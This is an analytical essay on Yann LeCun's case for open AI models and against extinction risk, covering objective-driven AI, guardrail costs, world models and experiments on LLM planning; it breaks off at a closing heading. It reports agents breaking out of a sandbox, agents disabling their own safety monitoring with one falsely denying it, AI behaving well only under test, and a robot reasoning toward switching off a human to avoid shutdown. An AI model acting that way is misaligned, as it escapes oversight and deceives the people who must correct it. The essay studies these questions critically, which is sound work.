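# Yann LeCun's case for open AI platforms and against fears of human extinction

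## Who Yann LeCun is and what they claim

Yann LeCun, born in France in 1960, is a computer scientist who helped make neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting many numerical weights, the dominant method in artificial intelligence. At AT&T Bell Labs, which LeCun joined in 1988, LeCun developed the convolutional neural network, a design for recognising images that driver-assistance systems and medical scanners still use. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's equivalent of a Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. In 2013 LeCun joined Meta, then called Facebook, to set up its research laboratory, FAIR. LeCun ran FAIR until 2018 and then became Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun described this career to the US Senate's intelligence committee in *Testimony of Yann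 LeCun* (2023). LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and now chairs Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, a start-up in Paris.

Outside research, LeCun is best known for arguing that AI does not threaten to wipe out humanity and that the basic AI models everyone will depend on should be open to all. Hinton and Bengio worry deeply about the dangers of AI. Forlini (2026) noted in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun is the only one of the three prizewinners who does not.

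### The terms of the debate

A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a neural network that developers train mainly to predict the next piece of text, and then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, though its maker may keep the training data and code private. LeCun usually calls such models "open source", a term that in ordinary software means the full source code is public. An open AI platform, in LeCun's sense, is a freely available base model on which other people build assistants for their own languages, cultures and uses.

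In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation, LeCun and Manyika (2026) define a world model as a model that predicts the state of the world at time t + 1 from its state at time t and an imagined action. In symbols, s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t)), where s is the state, a the action and f the model. A system with such a model can plan by applying f repeatedly to each candidate sequence of actions and searching for the sequence whose predicted end state is closest to the goal.

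Extinction risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes the death of all humans. This could happen if people lose control of a system or if someone uses one to kill.

### The argument against extinction

LeCun has never set the argument out as a proof, but the interviews and testimony since 2023 yield a fairly stable chain of premises:

1. Current LLMs lack world models and cannot really plan.
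2. More capable systems will arrive gradually.
3. Those systems will pursue only the goals that people give them.
4. Engineers can make them safe.

In a January 2024 interview with TIME, LeCun supported the first premise by comparing how much data an LLM and a young child take in. An LLM of that period learned from about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, of about two bytes each, for a total of 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A person would need 170,000 years to read that much text. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second, so the child has taken in roughly 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, about 50 times as much as the LLM. The interviewer objected that the text records all of human knowledge, while the child sees mostly shapes and movement. LeCun replied that most human knowledge is never written down, because people acquire it before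 they can speak.

LeCun's count of the bytes that reach a child's eyes doesn't show how much the child learns from them. Most of those bytes carry detail that nobody needs, and LeCun's own designs for world models discard the detail that they cannot predict.

LeCun has also narrowed the premise over time. In January 2024, LeCun told TIME that LLMs cannot invent anything new and roughly repeat their training data. By 12 October 2026, speaking in Seoul, LeCun made an exception for mathematics and software development, according to the Korean reporter 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. This is a big exception because both fields demand long chains of reasoning, and AI agents do most of their work through software.

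LeCun uses the premise that AI will arrive gradually to answer the fear that someone will switch on a vast computer and lose control of it within minutes, a scenario LeCun calls preposterous. LeCun argues that AI has to pass through something like a cat's intelligence before it reaches ours, and that engineers will learn from each stage. LeCun repeated the point in Seoul, according to 박, saying that AI advances step by step in many fields and so cannot produce a sudden superhuman ruler. Gradual progress helps only if engineers notice and correct the faults of each stage before the next one arrives.

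LeCun argues that humans like to dominate because evolution shaped them as a social species with a hierarchy. Orangutans are clever too, he says, but they live largely alone and have no such drive. In his view, nobody needs to build the drive into a machine, and nobody would buy a machine that had it. Hinton could accept this premise and still expect disaster, because his worry does not depend on a drive to dominate. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reported Hinton's view that AI systems care chiefly about achieving whatever goal people give them, and may work out subgoals on the way that make them want to be rid of people.

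An incident in July 2026 fits both readings. Agents built by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without any human directing the attack. LeCun told Forlini that the agents did exactly what their makers had asked and that OpenAI had badly designed the sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain them. If he is right, the agents had no desire for power. It would also mean that a system can seriously harm a third party while carrying out an ordinary assigned task, which is close to what Hinton describes.

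In a 2023 TIME interview, *Yann LeCun*, LeCun proposed hard-wiring objectives into AI systems so that they cannot produce output that violates those objectives. LeCun calls this design objective-driven AI, and compared making AI safe to making jet airliners safe. LeCun said that Hinton and Bengio cannot imagine how to make such systems safe. LeCun attributed the split with Hinton partly to Hinton's belief that LLMs are smarter than LeCun thinks they are, and to Hinton's greater hope that they lead to human-level AI. The two also differ on theory, since LeCun denies that greater intelligence brings any wish to take over. Experiments can help settle the disagreement about LLMs, but whether greater intelligence brings a wish to take over is harder to test before more intelligent systems exist.

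### The argument for open platforms

The case for openness starts from a forecast about everyday life:

1. AI assistants will mediate most of the information that people receive.
2. A few companies must not control those assistants.
3. Only open platforms can prevent such control.
4. Openness also speeds up safety work.

LeCun expects people to stop using search engines and instead ask an AI assistant that is with them all day. Whoever trains that assistant will have great influence over what its users read and believe. In March 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun called the concentration of power through proprietary AI a much bigger danger than everything else. LeCun likes to compare assistants to the press, arguing that a democracy needs many assistants for the same reason it needs many newspapers.

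LeCun gets from there to openness by comparing AI assistants to Wikipedia. He told TIME in 2024 that no company on the US West Coast could have written Wikipedia. In his view, no company can train an assistant that serves every language and set of values either. People around the world would have to help with the training, and he expects them to do that for a common platform but not for somebody else's product. This is the boldest step in his argument, because competition between several closed companies, or regulation of them, might also keep control dispersed. LeCun needs a reason why neither would be enough.

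LeCun makes two arguments that open release improves safety. In his Senate testimony, he argued that it lets many more researchers test a model, find its weaknesses and fix them in public. In the 2024 interview, he added that if everyone shares the technology, progress is as fast as possible and malicious users always trail behind.

This second argument depends on the first when it comes to misuse. A developer who has published a model's weights cannot withdraw them, and anyone who downloads the model can try to remove the restraints the developer trained into it. If the worst result is more fraud and propaganda, a society might well accept that in exchange for many independent assistants, but no amount of cultural diversity would make up for extinction. LeCun concedes this, saying in the 2023 interview that for people who believe the risks are existential, "the trade-off is not a trade-off",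 though LeCun thinks that belief is a big jump.

LeCun's two arguments are also in tension. Assistants that supply nearly everything people know would have to be far better than the models of early 2024. But when TIME asked about misuse that year, LeCun answered that the models were too weak to matter, citing a report by the research institute RAND that, in LeCun's summary, found they did nothing to help people make bioweapons. LeCun acknowledged that future systems are "a different story". For those, LeCun relies on well-behaved AI, in more and better hands, to defeat badly behaved AI, and compares this to the role of police and armies. The interviewer pointed out that police and armies hold a monopoly on force, which open models would take away. LeCun replied that plenty of Americans own powerful weapons even though the police have a legal monopoly. That example shows that a society can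 survive without a strict monopoly on weapons, but not that defenders would win a contest between AI systems.

### What LeCun does not claim

In the conversation with Manyika, LeCun said there is "no question" that machines will one day match humans in all domains, including science. LeCun expects people to work with systems smarter than they are while remaining in charge. LeCun also told TIME in 2024 that there are millions of ways to build a bad or dangerous AI system. In the 2023 interview, LeCun described safety as a problem that engineers have not even begun to solve, because nobody yet has a good design for a superintelligent system.

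LeCun's limits on openness are looser. LeCun told the Senate that not every model can or should be open and that proprietary models have a role, but did not say which models should stay closed, a detail any policy would need to specify. Four months later, TIME asked whether Meta's open approach would still be right as its models neared human-level intelligence, and LeCun's "first-order answer" was yes. In 2026, LeCun and Manyika discussed whether safety or geopolitics might justify publishing less. LeCun accepted that a laboratory could raise its threshold for making research public, but said this would slow the laboratory down.

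LeCun is also vague about when human-level AI will come. In the 2026 conversation with Manyika, LeCun said it would come "at some point in the future", after a few conceptual breakthroughs that nobody has yet made. LeCun restated the case most recently in Seoul that October, saying that present AI is not smart enough to control humanity, but 박's report of the event gives no year for human-level AI. Capacity, a trade publication, concluded from another interview that human-level AI is not coming any time soon. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, put it at five to ten years away when both spoke at Davos in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Because LeCun gives no date, it is hard to say what would count against the forecast, other than human-level AI arriving.

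### How the position developed, and LeCun's interests

In May 2023 Hinton and Bengio signed a one-sentence statement, organised by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. LeCun did not sign it. He testified to the Senate in September, and on 5 December 2023 Meta and IBM launched the AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and research bodies that promotes open AI.

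Fortune (2025) reported that LeCun confirmed the departure from Meta on 18 November 2025. The company was then turning towards more powerful LLM-based models under a new chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang. Since then, LeCun has criticised LLMs more harshly. In December 2025, in The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025), LeCun said that the plan to reach superintelligence by scaling up LLMs would never work, and that the hard part was reaching dog-level intelligence. Brown University (2026) reported a lecture in which LeCun called the industry's bet on human-level LLMs "complete BS". *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) covered a Paris conference in July where LeCun took a milder tone, saying that LLMs are useful but will not lead to real intelligence.

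According to the headline of Fortune's 1 October 2026 interview, LeCun has "zero concerns" about human extinction. In the article itself, LeCun is not worried "at all" about extinction, but the phrase "zero concerns" refers to the recent incidents with rogue agents, which LeCun considers entirely preventable. The distinction matters a little because those incidents have happened, so a reader can check LeCun's explanation of them against the record. Later that month in Seoul, LeCun opposed the calls from Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI to slow AI development.

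LeCun has had money and reputation at stake on both questions. While LeCun was its chief AI scientist, Meta gave away the weights of its Llama models, so LeCun's case for openness also supported the company's strategy. LeCun admitted in the 2023 interview that working at Meta "colors my opinion, to some extent", but added that the job also showed how such companies really make decisions. AMI Labs exists to build the alternative to LLMs, and its investors need to believe that LLMs will stall. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, describes AMI Labs as explicitly premised on not using LLMs, and reports that it raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, with perhaps no product for about five years.

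The dates are some evidence that LeCun's views don't simply follow his business interests. He was already calling LLMs an "off-ramp" from the road to intelligent machines in 2023, when his employer, Meta, was building them and AMI Labs did not exist. He still defended open research in 2026, after leaving Meta.

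## The argument that safe AI is an engineering problem

LeCun uses examples from animals to argue that AI systems will pursue only the goals people give them. He proposes a detailed design, called objective-driven AI, and compares AI with jet aircraft to argue that engineers can make those systems safe.

### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

In 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published an opinion piece in Scientific American, "Don't Fear the Terminator." *Don't Fear the Terminator* defines intelligence as the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal. The goal has to come from something other than intelligence. They argued that natural selection gave animals an instinct to survive, and that AI systems never went through natural selection. Besides the solitary orangutan, they cited Asian elephants, whose females cooperate closely without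 a clear hierarchy while the males fight over mates. They concluded that the urge to dominate is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence.

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety disputes the premise about natural selection. According to Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, he thinks competition between companies and between armies already selects among AI systems, and will favour selfish ones.

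Even if LeCun and Zador are right about animals, Hinton's worry about subgoals remains, because an intelligent creature can do great harm without wanting to dominate anyone. People have, for example, cleared much of the orangutans' forest for timber and palm oil.

The general form of this worry is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and staying switched on. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves a Facebook thread about the article, in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell put this worry to LeCun. In Russell's toy problem, a robot earns a reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the human would otherwise switch the robot off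 with probability p. The robot earns 1 − p on average if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button. Its best policy is therefore to press the button, however small p is, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct.

LeCun accepted the logic and denied that it mattered. He wrote that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine open-ended goals without safeguards, and compared it to building cars without brakes. In Russell's toy problem the safeguard is easy to add. If harming the human costs the robot c, pressing the button earns only 1 − c, and the robot leaves the human alone whenever c is larger than p. LeCun also argued that:

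- the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee;
- engineers can add new terms to its objective when it misbehaves;
- any machine is open to physical attack;
- a specialised machine could defeat a rogue one, an early form of "my good AI against your bad AI".

LeCun added that subgoals are much weaker drives than built-in ones, because otherwise orangutans would try to dominate too. This fits animals better than it fits the machine LeCun later proposed. In a planner that minimises a total cost, a subgoal matters exactly as much as it helps to lower that total. It is also possible that orangutans seek little power because they could do little with it.

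Russell answered that companies do give powerful systems bad objectives. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook stopped maximising clicks several years earlier as evidence that people correct such mistakes, but Russell took the example as evidence that they make them. Both are right about Facebook, whose engineers could change the objective whenever they liked. Russell fears a system that has reason to stop engineers from changing its objective. LeCun described the disagreement in much the same way, as being about the risk of accidentally building a system that is powerful enough to threaten humanity and has a bad objective nobody can modify.

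Bengio, who moderated, suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem and that Russell would not. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, later complained in a *review of debate on instrumental convergence* that nobody had debated how likely seeking power is to be the best strategy, given the real world and the objectives a machine might plausibly have. Russell's robot example shows that seeking power is the best strategy for some objectives, but how common those objectives are among machines with safeguards depends on the safeguards.

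### How objective-driven AI would work

LeCun set out a design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), a position paper. It has six modules:

1. Perception estimates the current state of the world from sensor data.
2. The world model predicts the states that would follow from a proposed sequence of actions. LeCun wants it to be a JEPA (Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture), which predicts an abstract summary of the future and ignores detail it cannot predict.
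3. The cost module gives each state a number for how bad it is. Part of this number is the intrinsic cost, which engineers fix in advance. The rest comes from a critic, which learns to predict future intrinsic cost.
4. The actor searches for the action sequence with the lowest total predicted cost, carries out the first action or two, and then plans again.
5. Short-term memory stores states and their costs, from which the critic learns.
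6. The configurator prepares the other modules for each task.

In the paper's notation, the cost of a state is C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s), where IC is the intrinsic cost and TC is the critic's trainable cost. Each is a weighted sum of simpler costs, and the configurator sets the weights. The cost of a plan is the sum of C(s) over the states that the world model predicts.

Much of this is established engineering. Control engineers have used the cycle of planning, acting and planning again for decades, and call it model-predictive control. LeCun's version differs in that the system learns the world model and part of the cost function from data.

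The 2022 paper mentions safety guardrails only in passing. They become prominent in later talks such as the one at MIT in July 2023, for which LeCun (2023), in *Objective-Driven AI*, divided the cost into a task objective, which measures the distance from the goal, and guardrail objectives, which nobody can change and which apply to every predicted state. Putting the paper's weights together with the talk's terms gives this planning rule:

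choose a(0), …, a(T−1) to minimise Σₜ [ K(s(t)) + Σᵢ wᵢ Gᵢ(s(t)) ], where s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t))

Here K is the task cost, each Gᵢ is a guardrail cost with weight wᵢ, f is the world model, and t runs over the T predicted states.

For example, a robot might have to carry a box across a warehouse. Plan A goes straight down an aisle where a person is standing. It is quick, with a task cost of 1, but its guardrail cost is 10. Plan B takes a longer route, with a task cost of 3 and a guardrail cost of 0.

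| Situation | Total for plan A | Total for plan B | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail weight 1 | 1 + 10 = 11 | 3 + 0 = 3 | B |
| Guardrail weight 0.1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 3 + 0 = 3 | A |
| Any weight, but the world model misses the person | 1 + 0 = 1 | 3 + 0 = 3 | A |

The robot switches to the dangerous plan when the weight falls below 0.2. The guardrail is the same at every weight, so keeping it fixed is not enough if another module can turn its weight down. LeCun recognized this danger and warned in the paper that letting the configurator adjust the intrinsic cost in complex ways could make the system's basic drives, including its guardrails, hard to control.

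A hard constraint avoids the problem of weights. The planner rejects every plan whose predicted guardrail cost exceeds a limit, then picks the lowest-cost plan from the rest, so plan A fails however much time it saves. In his talks, LeCun describes guardrails both as costs to minimise and as constraints to satisfy, which give different levels of protection. Sometimes no plan satisfies the constraints. A warehouse robot can then stop where it is, but an aircraft in flight cannot. A constraint also doesn't help if the world model misses the person, because plan A then appears to break no rule.

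LeCun told the MIT audience that minimising costs "gives guarantees". If the system finds the true minimum, this guarantees only that its plan is the best one according to the stated costs and the predicted states. In the 2022 paper, the system can also act without planning. To save computation, it can train a fast policy that imitates its earlier plans. The policy acts directly on what the system perceives, without using the world model or the costs, so no guardrail checks the action beforehand.

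### What the guardrails should contain

Steven Byrnes, who works full time on the safety of brain-like AI, objects that LeCun never explains what to put in the intrinsic cost. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes examines the drives LeCun suggests, including hunger, pain and curiosity. A machine that dislikes running low on power, and works out that people might not recharge it, has a reason to secure its own supply. These drives would thus recreate the problem that LeCun told Russell was easy to avoid.

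The paper also suggests social drives, such as pleasure at the joy of people nearby. Byrnes imagines engineers building one by paying people to rate video frames for joy and praise, training a network to copy the ratings, and making that network a fixed part of the cost module. A machine could then earn a perfect score by strapping people to beds and drugging them until they thanked it. The network and the critic would also have to score situations unlike any in their training data, while the planner searched for the possible futures that score best, including those that score well by mistake.

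Byrnes grants that a solution probably exists, since some mechanism in human brains produces kindness. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* is an early sketch that leaves nearly everything unspecified, but Byrnes argues that motives are a special case, and that a plan to create a new intelligent species should stop until its authors know how to make that species care about people. A sympathetic response, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, proposes changes to the architecture that might meet the objection.

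LeCun answers that people have long experience designing objectives. In the MIT slides he wrote that engineers will solve the problem by trial and error in sandboxes, and that designing objectives for people and for superhuman entities is called "law making". He uses "superhuman entities" to mean companies and governments, as he had explained to Russell. He thinks machines will be easier to govern than either, because engineers can edit a machine's objective directly, whereas lawmakers can only threaten punishment.

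This is a good reason to expect that people can correct some mistakes, but it is a weaker answer to Byrnes. Legislators can forbid assault in a few words because citizens and judges already know what assault is, while the designers of a cost module have to supply that understanding in code. LeCun also conceded in 2019 that laws sometimes fail to restrain companies and governments. And legislators correct laws by amending them, which is hard to reconcile with guardrails that nobody can change. LeCun's design could put the amendments in the trainable part of the cost, but then part of the system's safety would depend on what it has learned.

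### Planners and mistaken world models

The robot that misses the person is an example of model exploitation, in which a planner chooses a plan that looks good only because the world model is wrong about it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a paper from the University of Edinburgh and Stanford, investigates when this can happen. It defines two world models as exploitable if they rank two policies, or rules for choosing actions, in opposite order by expected total reward. The warehouse robot meets this definition because its model ranks A above B, although B is better in reality.

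The central theorem applies to problems with finitely many states and actions. It covers any set of policies that contains an open region, meaning that the set includes every slight variation on some policy. On such a set, any two models are exploitable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them rates all the policies the same. The result also holds for the set of all policies within a small margin of the best, so keeping only good policies does not help.

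The paper also works out how far ahead a planner can safely look. Let δ be the largest error in the model's predicted probabilities for any single step, from 0 for a perfect model to 1, and let ε be the largest reversal that the designer will tolerate. If each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, no reversal exceeds ε as long as the effective planning horizon is at most

H = ½ [ (1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ) ]

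With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the planner can plan H = 11 steps ahead. Making the model a hundred times more accurate, with δ = 0.0001, raises H to 101 steps, about nine times as far.

LeCun's best reply is hierarchical planning. The MIT slides describe a journey from New York University to Paris, in which a high-level model plans a few large steps, such as getting to the airport, and lower levels fill in the details. Each level therefore plans fewer steps ahead. But a model of large, abstract steps may make larger errors on each one, and the 2022 paper calls hierarchical planning a largely unsolved problem.

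The theorem is weaker than its title may suggest. It proves that some pair of policies will be ranked in the wrong order, but not that a planner would find that pair or that the mistake would hurt anyone. It applies to every kind of imperfect model, so it gives no reason to prefer LLMs to LeCun's design. It also ranks policies by a single total, which suits weighted penalties better than hard constraints. It does show that even an accurate model, if imperfect, can mislead a planner about which of two policies is better.

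Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works. They argue that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish safety, partly because a compressed representation of the world may keep the details required for a task but lose those required for safety. This applies directly to JEPA, whose main attraction is that it leaves out detail. Experiments, including those in which JEPA models control robots or park vehicles, can test how often such errors matter in practice. LeCun doesn't claim to have solved this, and the MIT slides list planning with inaccurate world models as an open problem.

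### The comparison with jets

LeCun argues that engineers will solve most of these difficulties, as they did with aircraft. In this comparison, an AI system corresponds to an airliner, harmful behaviour to a crash, and sandbox trials to test flights. LeCun told Russell that early jetliners lost wings and early cars had no seat belts. According to 박, he went further in Seoul in October 2026, saying that AI development with proper safety standards is safer than building jets.

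The comparison with jets has some merit. Nobody proved that jets were safe before building one, and engineers needed real engines to study before they could make them safe. LeCun said in 2019 that until someone has the beginnings of a design for autonomous AI, arguing about its dangers is like arguing about the sex of angels.

Trial and error in aviation also killed people. In 1954 two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners in service, broke up in flight within three months of each other, killing 56. Investigators traced the cause to metal fatigue only after the second crash. They could do so because the accidents were limited and left wreckage to study, whereas nobody would be left to learn from an accident that killed everyone. This objection holds only if AI could fail on that scale without smaller failures coming first. LeCun denies that it could, because he expects progress to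 be gradual.

Jets are also a favorable example, because people remember them as proof that engineering can make a technology safe only after it succeeded. Hydrogen-filled passenger airships failed. To predict how AI will turn out, one would have to count the technologies that people abandoned as well as those they made safe.

Unlike an engine on a test stand, a capable AI system might also work out that it is being tested and behave well until the test ends. More testing would then give false reassurance. LeCun would say that a system with the right objectives has no reason to do this, but testing is meant to establish whether the system has those objectives.

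Aircraft manufacturers and AI companies also have different incentives. A manufacturer whose planes crash loses its customers, but the AI researcher David Krueger argues that protection from extinction is a common good, so companies will supply too little of it, as economists would expect. When LeCun says that only a fool would leave out the brakes, he assumes that whoever builds the car bears the losses from a crash.

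### The agent incidents of 2026

In 2019 LeCun told Russell that essentially no AI system was autonomous, so AI systems could not spontaneously depart from what they had learned to do. This was no longer true by July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. LeCun blames the sandbox for the break-in, and he told Forlini that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. Others partly agree. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said OpenAI's management was responsible for the break-in. Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning pioneer who also regards superintelligence as science fiction, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that many of the young people at such companies have never done disciplined engineering.

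If the sandboxes were badly built, better ones would have prevented the break-in, and LeCun is right to call it an engineering failure. But his method for making AI safe is trial and error in sandboxes. A laboratory that cannot contain an agent during a test cannot use that method safely, and LeCun says many laboratories lack the skill.

Some later incidents are harder to blame on poor containment. In October, ABC News (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that two agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI said the cause might be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. Poor containment can explain how the agents were able to weaken the monitoring, but not why they did. Instrumental convergence predicts that agents will remove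 obstacles to their tasks, though two unexplained cases are weak evidence for a general law.

LeCun can fairly reply that these agents are built on LLMs and lack the fixed guardrails he proposes, so the incidents don't test his design. But they are evidence against the assumption that developers will include adequate safeguards before they deploy a powerful system.

OpenAI has responded by adopting more of the engineering practice that LeCun recommends. In November, it announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) that it would use safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written safety cases for railways and nuclear plants. To write a convincing one for the agents that weakened their monitoring, OpenAI would need the explanation it lacked in October.

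## What experiments show about language models and world models

LeCun's case against fears of human extinction starts from the premise that LLMs lack world models and cannot really plan. Researchers can test this premise directly and run similar tests on the JEPA planners he wants to build instead. He supports the premise mainly with two calculations, one about data and one about errors.

### The data argument

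The first is LeCun's estimate that a four-year-old, after 16,000 waking hours, has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, some 50 times as much as an LLM's training text. TIME's transcript also gives 60,000 hours partway through the calculation. This is probably a slip, because that figure would make the child's total more than 200 times the training text.

LeCun's arithmetic is correct, but it measures the capacity of the optic nerve, so it counts a child who stares at a blank wall for an hour as taking in 72 gigabytes. Children who are blind from birth receive almost none of the 10¹⁵ bytes, yet they learn to talk, reason and find their way around. LeCun could answer that they learn from touch, sound and movement. That is a good argument that experience beyond text matters, but it also implies that the optic nerve's capacity is the wrong figure to cite for it.

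Video models are also a problem for the byte count. Cosmos, a video generator from the chip maker NVIDIA, trained on 20 million hours of video, according to *V-JEPA 2* (2025), a paper from Meta. That is 1,250 times the hours a four-year-old has been awake, yet Cosmos has nothing like a four-year-old's skill with objects. LeCun would blame the method, since he wrote in the 2023 MIT slides that generative prediction, in which a model predicts the data itself, works only for text and other data made of discrete symbols. He may well be right, but that is an argument about architecture, which comparing byte totals cannot settle.

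### The compounding-error argument

The same slides contain LeCun's second calculation. An LLM writes one token at a time. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens stays correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token independently has a 1% chance of making an answer wrong, a 100-token answer has a 37% chance of being correct, and a 1,000-token answer has about a 0.004% chance. LeCun concluded that LLMs are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

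The formula assumes that e is the same for every token, whatever came before, and that a model never recovers from an error. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) adopts both assumptions. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the longest task it completes with probability s has about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. A model with 99% accuracy per step therefore has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps, and one with 99.9% accuracy has the same chance with about 693 steps. So even if LeCun's assumptions hold, a small gain in accuracy can make much longer tasks possible.

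They then gave real models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common five-letter words, followed by one word per turn, and asked them to keep a running total. The prompt supplied all the knowledge and the whole plan, so a model could fail only in carrying it out. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model that made almost no mistakes on the first turn, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. The errors were not independent either. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, models, including larger ones, made more mistakes afterwards, so LeCun's formula overestimated their accuracy.

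Models trained to write out their reasoning before answering did much better. Such Qwen3 models stayed accurate even when every earlier total in the record was wrong. When the researchers asked for many additions in a single turn, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four, while R1, the version that reasons first, managed more than 100. GPT-5 reached 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy. By LeCun's formula, writing thousands of extra tokens should make a correct answer less likely, but in these tests it made one far more likely. Sinha and colleagues caution that success at such an artificial task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

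Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, attacked the assumption that errors are permanent. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time. With 20 disks the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move to a separate call to an LLM and repeated the call until one answer led every other by k votes. If the right answer comes up with probability p and only one wrong answer competes with it, the vote picks the right one with probability

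1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

For p = 0.99 and k = 4, the chance of a wrong move falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 100 million, and the chance of finishing the whole puzzle without a mistake is about 99%. Their system finished it with no mistakes. But someone had already divided the task into steps small enough to vote on, and working out those steps is much of what LeCun means by planning.

On realistic tasks, agents still fail more often as the work gets longer. Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), proposed that an agent runs a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. Ord later concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that the usual data cannot show this, because a mixture of easy and hard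 tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve. Zhao found some evidence from repeated runs of the same tasks that the risk rises instead, though only under assumptions that the data cannot verify. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also reports a rising risk, with performance collapsing in as few as 16 self-directed steps.

The risk per minute has nevertheless kept falling from one generation of models to the next. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, found that this length had grown exponentially at a steady rate, doubling about every seven months on software tasks. LeCun was right that errors accumulate, but wrong to assume that developers could not keep reducing the error rate. Whether he was also wrong about the "major redesign" depends on what counts as one. Training a model to reason at length is a substantial change, but the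 model still writes one token after another, which is the feature LeCun blamed.

### World models and planning inside LLMs

Whether LLMs have world models depends partly on how "world model" is defined. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, complains that the term has come to stand for everything present AI lacks, according to *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026). Experimenters avoid this problem by choosing a small world whose true state they know, then checking whether a model keeps track of it.

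The best-known early experiment used the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small network called Othello-GPT on lists of legal moves, without showing it a board or the rules. They could read the position of the discs from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to change a disc, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. So a network trained only to predict the next symbol can form a working model of what the symbols describe.

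Vafa and colleagues (2024) devised stricter tests in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. One of their networks learned from turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. Two routes that end at the same junction leave the same onward routes open, so a network with an accurate map should treat them alike. A network trained on random routes scored 100% on this test when it covered only the next turn, but 50% when it covered longer continuations. Vafa and colleagues also forced the networks to take detours. The result has been described as a system that suggests sensible routes until someone asks for a diversion, and then does badly.

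Vafa and colleagues put two Othello networks through similar tests. The one trained on randomly generated games recovered the true rules and played almost perfectly even when forced to change its moves, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately. Both networks were trained to predict the next symbol, so that method cannot explain the difference. Strong players reach only a narrow range of positions, and a network that sees only those can do well without learning the whole game. The results suggest that more varied data could repair some of the flaws that LeCun attributes to LLMs. They also show that good performance in ordinary conditions does not prove that a network has an accurate model.

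In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported some evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans when writing verse. They asked it to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Internal features for the word "rabbit" were active before the model began the second line, which ended with that word. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit", and when they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green". The model had selected the final word in advance and written the line towards it, which refutes the idea that an LLM never looks beyond the next token. But the experiment did not show planning in LeCun's sense, which requires predicting the results of several courses of action and comparing them.

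### What LLM-based systems could do by late 2026

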